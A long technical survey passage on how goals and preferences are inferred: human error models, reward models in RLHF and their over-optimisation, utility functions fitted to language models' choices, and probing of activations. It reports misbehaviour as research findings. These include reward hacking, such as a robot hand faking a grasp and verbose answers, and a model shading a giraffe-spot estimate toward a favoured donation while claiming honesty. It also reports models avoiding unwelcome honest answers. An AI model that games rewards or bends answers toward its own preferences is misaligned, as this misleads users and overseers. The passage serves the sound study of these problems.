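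Part of the explanation may be that people differ. Only 70% of the participants who were supposed to teach fit the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations, this much variation reduced the teaching-minded robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too. A mixture of the two models predicted their behaviour much better than either model alone, but using it did not make the robot more accurate.

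Milli and Dragan give a small example, retold here with drinks, in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring goals. Someone wants tea three times, and picks up the teapot twice and a mug once. They want coffee six times, and pick up the coffee jar four times and a mug twice. Model 1 gives the correct frequencies for both drinks. Model 2 is right about tea but reverses the frequencies for coffee, so it predicts the mug two thirds of the time when the person wants coffee. The observed actions are four times as likely under model 1 as under model 2.

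Suppose a robot sees the person pick up a mug and has to guess the drink. It assumes tea and coffee are equally common. Model 1 then gives coffee a probability of 1/2, and model 2 gives it 2/3. In fact, two of the three mugs were for coffee, so model 2 makes the better inference.

Model 2 does better only because its error about mugs cancels out the robot's error about how often the person wants coffee. If the robot's estimate correctly had coffee twice as common as tea, model 1 would give the correct 2/3 and model 2 would give 4/5. Making one part of a model more realistic is sure to help only if the other parts are right.

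## Reward models and what happens when they are optimised

Companies that train chatbots learn much of what people want by asking raters to read a prompt and two answers and pick the better answer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Like the methods in the last section, it needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, and the usual assumption is very simple.

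### From comparisons to scores

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

This is the softmax rule applied to a single choice, so an answer that leads by 1 point again wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

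Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers change the chatbot itself to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot's policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its policy before this training. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted. If every answer it now gives is $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as probable as before, it has drifted by 1 nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps its answers varied.

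### Comparing scores across prompts

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Suppose two answers to a request for a recipe score 2 and 1, and two answers to a question about chest pain score 0 and −2. Adding 5 to both medical scores gives 5 and 3. The formula still gives a 73% chance that raters choose the higher-scoring recipe and an 88% chance that they choose the higher-scoring medical answer. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, no amount of data can determine the constant for each prompt.

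This is potential shaping in a one-step task, and it is just as harmless while the environment stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term also doesn't affect best-of-$n$ sampling, which ranks answers to one prompt, or GRPO, a common training method that compares each score with the average for other answers to the same prompt.

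The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. If a developer has a doctor check every answer that scores below 1, the doctor will see both medical answers under the first set of scores and neither under the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score has no meaning as a probability, and that using scores to block unsafe answers or to choose between models requires a separate calibration step. In practice, scores can differ between prompts by more than a constant. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relationship between an answer's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt.

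Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, met this difficulty when they tried to train a chatbot to treat men and women alike. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's gender or race. The average scores under the two prompts might differ because the answers differ in quality, or because of the arbitrary constant. To cancel the constant, they rewrote the answers meant for a man so that they referred to a woman, then scored both sets of answers under the woman's prompt. They also did the reverse. Of the five training methods they compared, AI judges rated the answers from this one the most even-handed.

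Comparisons between answers to different prompts could determine the constants, up to one number shared by all prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons. Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons of trajectories leave nothing undetermined relies on them. But raters may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of medical advice.

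### What the size of a gap means

The gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt depends partly on the assumed distribution of errors in the comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each comparison contains a random error with a logistic distribution. Under that assumption, if 73% agreement corresponds to a gap of 1 point, 99% agreement corresponds to 4.6 points. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution, 99% agreement corresponds to 3.8 points.

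The two assumptions are hard to tell apart. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, logistic errors imply that A beats C 88% of the time, and normal errors imply 89%. Both give the same order, so the choice does not affect best-of-$n$ sampling. It can affect reinforcement learning, which weighs the size of a reward gap against the drift penalty.

Even when the noise model is correct, the gap between two answers' rewards measures how reliably raters prefer one answer, which may not reflect how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 60% prefer a safe answer to one that recommends a dangerous dose, because many don't notice the danger. The spelling mistake then lowers the reward by 4.6 points, while the dangerous dose lowers it by only 0.4.

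### Raters who want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as their tastes or the criteria they use. When hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

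Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like detailed ones. Answer A is short, B is detailed, and C is detailed but rambling. The first group ranks them A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its win rates add up to 1.4. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, though most raters prefer A to B. Without the comparisons involving C, A would have scored highest.

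Raters who understand this have a reason to lie. If the first group claims to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins.

The pooled data also don't show why people disagree. A 60–40 split between A and B could come from two groups with firm opinions, or from people who all lean slightly towards A. If the data don't record who made each choice, the two cases produce the same data. In the first case, a chatbot could please nearly everyone by asking whether they want a short answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden context and made the chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

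Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that raters' choices can form cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### A rare answer with the highest score

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the better of two answers. High accuracy does not limit the harm that optimisation can do.

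Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers to a prompt is harmful, and the reward model scores harmful answers highest but ranks all the others correctly. If we draw two answers at random, it ranks them wrongly only when exactly one is harmful. This happens just under 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.001 × 0.999), so the model's accuracy is slightly above 99.8%. But best-of-$n$ sampling returns a harmful answer whenever the sample contains one.

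| Answers sampled | Drift (nats) | Chance that the chosen answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | More than 99.9% |

The drift here is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reinforcement learning can reach harmful answers with less drift, because it responds to the size of the error as well as the ranking. Ideally, it multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If the harmless answers all have the same score and the harmful ones score $7\beta$ higher, the trained chatbot gives a harmful answer 52% of the time after only 2.9 nats of drift.

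Unlimited comparisons would correct the reward model in this example, since raters would eventually see enough harmful answers. But a developer who tests it on 1,000 random pairs should expect to find only about two mistakes.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the harm grows with optimisation. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a chatbot against each. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

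If $d$ is the square root of the drift, the true gain from best-of-$n$ sampling closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta' d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the drift in nats. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance.

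Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the fitted score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher fitted scores would still raise the true score, though by less than expected. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the relationship between the two scores no longer holds.

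Later work found that over-optimisation still occurs when developers leave out the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had shown that the score can be written in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when developers compare two answers to the same prompt, so they can train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods of this kind follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimisation.

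The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and raters make $M$ comparisons. The largest possible gain with a drift of at most $K$ nats is roughly

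$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log 2M\}},$$

if every answer is relevant to every prompt. The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. Going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from about 3.6 standard deviations to 5.2.

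The formula also suggests how far to optimise. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds 2.3 to $\log M$, which justifies about 2.3 more nats of drift. Drifting further risks over-optimisation, but stopping sooner leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth. For their smallest fitted model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results hardly distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%, which rules it out. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for larger models trained on noise-free labels.

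### Why accuracy does not predict training results

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a chatbot's own answers to a prompt are spread. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely, and the further they are above the average, the faster this happens. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank three answers perfectly, but training on them will hardly change the chatbot.

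Razin and colleagues prove that low variance in a reward model's scores makes training slow, however accurate the model is. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement grows tenfold. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 would raise the variance, so they first put all the reward models on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the chatbot actually produces, even if it clearly separates answers the chatbot never gives.

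They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot, again using a reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained reward models on comparisons of the chatbot's own answers, comparisons from an existing dataset, or a mixture of the two. They also shrank the gaps between the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on the existing dataset | Reward variance |
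|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the chatbot's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on the existing dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True scores | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True scores with smaller gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Training on the true scores with smaller gaps between them improved the chatbot much more slowly than training on several less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one fitted reward model raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself. With longer training, the fitted models stopped helping sooner than the true score did, and some started to make the chatbot worse.

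After one pass, the gain in true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the existing dataset. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one deliberately distorted, so they do not show that accuracy is usually harmful. Razin and colleagues also find that the best reward model differs between chatbots. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the size of the gaps does not matter, and they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

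Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast with a public benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models. Those with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models from the chatbot, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. They also dropped when the reward model and the chatbot were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend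 copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

### Features that go with quality

A reward model can be accurate because it responds to something that usually accompanies quality. Suppose longer answers in the comparisons are always more informative. A score based on length and one based on information then fit equally well, and no number of similar comparisons would distinguish them. The two scores diverge under optimisation, because a chatbot can add words more easily than information. Gao and colleagues saw chatbots trained this way give very long answers when a short one would have been better.

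Researchers can test what a reward model responds to by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for several features. Reward models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

Further training on edited pairs reduced the preference for length to 45.2% and the preference for jargon to about 23%. Scores on the original RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. The benchmark therefore barely distinguished reward models that relied heavily on these features from ones that relied on them much less.

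Some of the features that reward models favour are harder to see. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *CHARM* that reward models give disproportionately high scores to answers written by certain language models. They reduced this bias by using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots. Demir and colleagues found that a widely used reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a man or a white person. The difference was larger for answers originally written for those prompts, so it was not just an arbitrary constant added to the scores of every answer to a prompt. Before reinforcement learning, their chatbot gave each group answers of similar quality. Afterwards, it wrote different answers for different groups because the reward model scored these higher.

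### Fresh comparisons and limits on drift

Developers can address these problems by limiting how far the chatbot drifts, asking raters to compare its new answers, retraining the reward model and repeating the process. In the earlier example, only about 0.2% of pairs from the original chatbot contain one harmful and one harmless answer. After best-of-1,000 sampling, nearly half do. If raters recognise the harm, a few dozen new comparisons will expose an error that thousands of the original ones might have missed.

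*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using a small chatbot, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the drift passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high drift. The best method kept the comparisons from every round and restarted from the original chatbot each time. Using only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

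The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. Under some simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that $k$ rounds give a gain proportional to $\log k$, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. Wolf and colleagues also found that a badly over-optimised chatbot rarely recovered if training continued from that point.

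Limiting drift helps too, but mainly by stopping the optimisation early. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on drift did not raise the true score achieved at any given amount of drift. The right limit depends on the method. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning gave a harmful answer 52% of the time after 2.9 nats of drift, while best-of-100 sampling did so 9.5% of the time after 3.6 nats. Aouad and colleagues' rule for setting the limit assumes developers choose all the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover repeated rounds.

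Repeated rounds correct the reward model mainly for the answers that one chatbot gave during those rounds. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that reward functions learned alongside one agent could fail when used to train a new agent from scratch. A developer who reuses a reward model for a new chatbot, or uses its scores as evidence that a new chatbot behaves well, therefore needs to test the reward model again.

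Neither remedy helps when raters make consistent mistakes. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a judge that favours long answers, with no unbiased ratings to compare it with. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own experiments could not capture this kind of error, because they treated a reward model's scores as the truth. The experiments by Wolf, Aouad, Razin and their colleagues have the same limitation. If the harmful answer in the earlier example were code with a security flaw that raters could not see, they might choose it in every round.

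## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

The reward models in the last section score a chatbot's answers by what people prefer. Researchers have also fitted scores to the choices language models make, to find out whether the models have preferences of their own, including ones nobody meant to train into them.

### Twenty-three models and 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B" for the one they preferred. They asked each question ten times and in both orders.

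They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model with normally distributed noise. It assumes that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one question to the next around a mean $m_x$, with variance $v_x$. To compare $x$ with $y$, the model divides the gap between the means by the standard deviation of the difference:

$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, this probability is 84%. If both variances are 2, it is 69%.

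As with reward models, the choices determine only differences in utility relative to the noise. They do not show how much a language model cares about any of the outcomes compared with, say, following a user's instructions.

Larger language models gave more coherent answers. The largest models' answers formed a cycle in less than 1% of triples of outcomes, compared with a quarter for random answers. As models got larger, the fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results.

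Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny favouring any nationality when asked directly.

### Swapping the labels

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option had that label. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as indifference, and they average the choices across both orders of the options to get a 50–50 preference. Averaging made the fitted utilities more accurate on held-out choices.

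A weak preference combined with a strong habit of picking "A" can look like indifference. Suppose a model scores a car 0.5 higher than a sum of money, and the label "A" adds 3 to the score of whichever option carries it. Under the softmax rule, the model picks the car 97% of the time when it is option A and 8% of the time when it is option B, for an average of 52%. Averaging the score gaps (3.5 and −2.5) instead of the percentages cancels the effect of the label and recovers the difference of 0.5, which corresponds to choosing the car 62% of the time.

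Buchanan and Foster (2026) use this second correction in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. For the seven models whose internals are public, they could read the scores for "A" and "B" directly from the network.

The models passed several tests of stable preferences. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Their choices formed consistent chains at least 95% of the time, except Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which did so 86% of the time.

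They did much worse when irrelevant features of the question changed. In one test, both labels described the same portfolio, so an unbiased model should pick each label half the time. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index that is 1 for an even split and 0 for always picking the same label. In another test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, which should not affect the odds between the original two. Scores ranged from 0.920, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2, down to 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

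Google's Gemma 4 scored lowest in this test. But after correction for label position, a simple utility function explained about 98% of the variation in the gaps between Gemma's scores, the best fit of the seven models with public internals. A utility function can therefore fit very well even when the choices depend heavily on how the options are presented.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, which matters mostly when two options are close. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o's average utilities changed little when the language, wording or labels of the questions changed.

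### From ranking outcomes to acting on them

A language model might have learned from its training text how people tend to rank outcomes, and use this ranking only to answer questions about them, just as a person can rank the possible endings of a novel without doing anything to bring one about. A utility function's accuracy on held-out questions cannot rule this out, because those questions come from the same questionnaire as the ones used to fit it.

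To conclude that a model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, we need evidence that it keeps the same ranking outside the questionnaire and recognises when its actions affect an outcome. We also need evidence that the ranking influences its actions enough to matter alongside its instructions and habits. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) addresses part of this by asking models for their beliefs separately, so that a bad decision caused by a false belief is not mistaken for a bad preference. The paper notes that even this method describes only behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

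Besides the questionnaire, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore carries over to open questions, but the models were still only stating preferences, with no consequences.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

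Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models produce better work when that work would bring about an outcome the models rank highly. The study used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and outcomes from four domains. Three involved saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate utility function for each model in each domain. The 28 functions predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

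Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. In the animal domain, for example, it might write once to save 60 elephants and once to save one cockroach.

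Three other language models judged the two texts without knowing the prizes. Zhou and Ackerman collected 75 pairs of texts for each combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 pairs in total. The judges chose a winner in 3,865 of them. To check that the tasks and judges could detect a difference in quality, Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts that differed in other ways. The table leaves out ties.

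| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first prompt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks highly | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not urge it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred prize made no clear difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to do its best helped in 25 of them. The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement. The harmful prizes show that a sentence about the prize can affect the writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose these prizes because developers had probably trained models to avoid such things. They removed outright refusals before comparing the texts.

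The results also ruled out some simpler explanations. A larger gap in utility between the two prizes did not reliably lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Highly ranked prizes produced no better work than a standard prize, funding care at a children's hospital, although prompts urging more effort showed that there was plenty of room for improvement. On a set of coding problems, the models solved 57.7% for a highly ranked prize, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no prize.

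Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found in this way do not act as incentives, and that preferences that seem misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiments support this for the quality of these seven models' work. They did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied choices that language models had to act on. Twenty models chose between two tasks, named their choice on the first line of their answer, and then began the task. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors.

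In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. They nearly always preferred "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues had designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything.

As in the results of Mazeika and colleagues, different models had similar preferences, and more capable models had more coherent ones. Label position may explain part of the link between capability and coherence. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for the questions. For a set of professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

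In the second study, the model carries out the task it chooses, such as writing metaphors, whereas in the first it only states preferences about outcomes it does not affect, such as a fall in poverty. A company that lets AI agents pick their own work could use rankings like the second study's to predict which jobs the agents will leave undone, whatever explains their choices.

Requiring a model to do the task it chose does not show why it chose that task, though. The "leisure" questions came from the models' own free writing, so a tendency to produce that kind of text could explain both the writing and the choice. Wang and colleagues' results are also compatible with those of Zhou and Ackerman, because Wang and colleagues measured which task a model chose, while Zhou and Ackerman fixed the task and measured the quality of the work.

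### Why would the ranking not affect the work?

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers in standard preference tests with their choices in strategic games. Utility functions fitted to the tests put more weight on the partner's payoff and on the environment than functions fitted to the games. A researcher who used the tests to predict the games would therefore overestimate how generous the models are in the games. There may be no single preference behind both the test answers and the game choices.

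But some stated preferences do carry over to behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, all five advised users to give to the recipients they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers then told the models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. They found no effect on longer tasks. Recommending a charity is close to ranking it, so it is less surprising for preferences to carry over to advice than to performance.

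The effort a model makes can also follow its stated preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send bitcoin to various recipients using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is hard to explain if stated preferences affect only answers to questionnaires.

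Alternatively, the preferences may be real but weak, and show up only when little else determines the behaviour. The confidence interval in the prize experiment includes win rates of up to about 54%. Betley and colleagues also asked models to pick at random between two weekend activities for a user. Several models favoured activities they had rated highly, with correlations of up to 0.82, but the bias disappeared when they could use a tool that flipped a coin.

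Even this bias may not come from the models' own tastes. When Betley and colleagues asked models how good each activity would be for the user, GPT-5.5's ratings predicted its picks almost as well as its stated preferences did. For most models, stated preferences remained the better predictor after the researchers controlled for the ratings of user benefit.

The writing competition may also be a poor way to get a model to act on a preference. The prompts told models to focus solely on the topic, and a model could not know how much better its text had to be to win. By contrast, Betley and colleagues asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that a donation to a good or a bad cause depended on whether the estimate passed a threshold, so the model could see exactly which answers would help the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then changed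 its answer to 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

Models' responses also depend on the type of request. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models asked to argue for a position did so whatever their own view, but models asked for advice on a real decision responded less to the user's stated preference. An essay competition may be more like the first situation than the second. Models may also behave differently if a prompt looks like a test.

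The results on advice and persistence are evidence that these rankings sometimes affect other things a model does. They do not show whether the preferences are generally weak or writing quality is a poor measure of them, because the studies used different models and outcomes. A better test would fit one ranking to one model and use the same outcomes to measure its advice, persistence and quality of work. If persistence rose with utility but quality did not change, the writing competition would be failing to detect a preference that affects other behaviour.

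## What a probe can read and what the network uses

In the last section's experiments, researchers inferred a language model's preferences from what it wrote or did. They can also look inside the model. A network processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are called activations, and we can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

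A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. A researcher picks a layer, runs labelled examples through the network and records the activations $h$. Training then finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ for which

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

fits the labels best. The network itself does not change. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the predicted probability rises as an activation moves along it. Researchers have trained probes for parts of speech, malicious requests and even the truth of a statement.

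Suppose a probe can tell from a chatbot's activations, with 95% accuracy, whether a customer's message is angry. This accuracy supports the claim that the activations contain information about anger, though that claim still needs a check. It doesn't support the claim that the chatbot uses this information to write its reply, or that pushing the activations along the probe's direction would make the chatbot reply as if the customer were angry.

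The claims about use and about pushing are both counterfactual, and neither implies the other. The chatbot might use information about anger that lies along a different direction from the probe's. A strong push might change the reply by moving the activations to values they never normally take.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A flexible probe could score well by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 labels, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random and kept it wherever the word appeared. Because the assignments are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

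A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammatical labels and 71.2% on the random ones. Adding a layer to the probe raised these scores to 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer hardly helped with grammar but made memorising much easier, so the larger probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

The control task also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels was wider on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may have done better on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

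*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for removing the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb, so that a simple lookup table can solve the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell sharply when the probes read a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. The test is still useful for checking whether a probe owes its score to memorised words, but it cannot show whether the network uses what the probe reads.

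### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting information. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed the direction it had found. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

They trained another probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the part of the network that predicts words. If the network relies on the property, its predictions should get worse.

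They also removed the same number of random directions as a control, because deleting any part of an activation can hurt the network's performance. The deleted directions might also carry other information, so in a second control they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step to see whether its performance recovered.

The network was BERT, which predicted the right word about 94% of the time before any removal. The score is high because BERT could see the word in this test.

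| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
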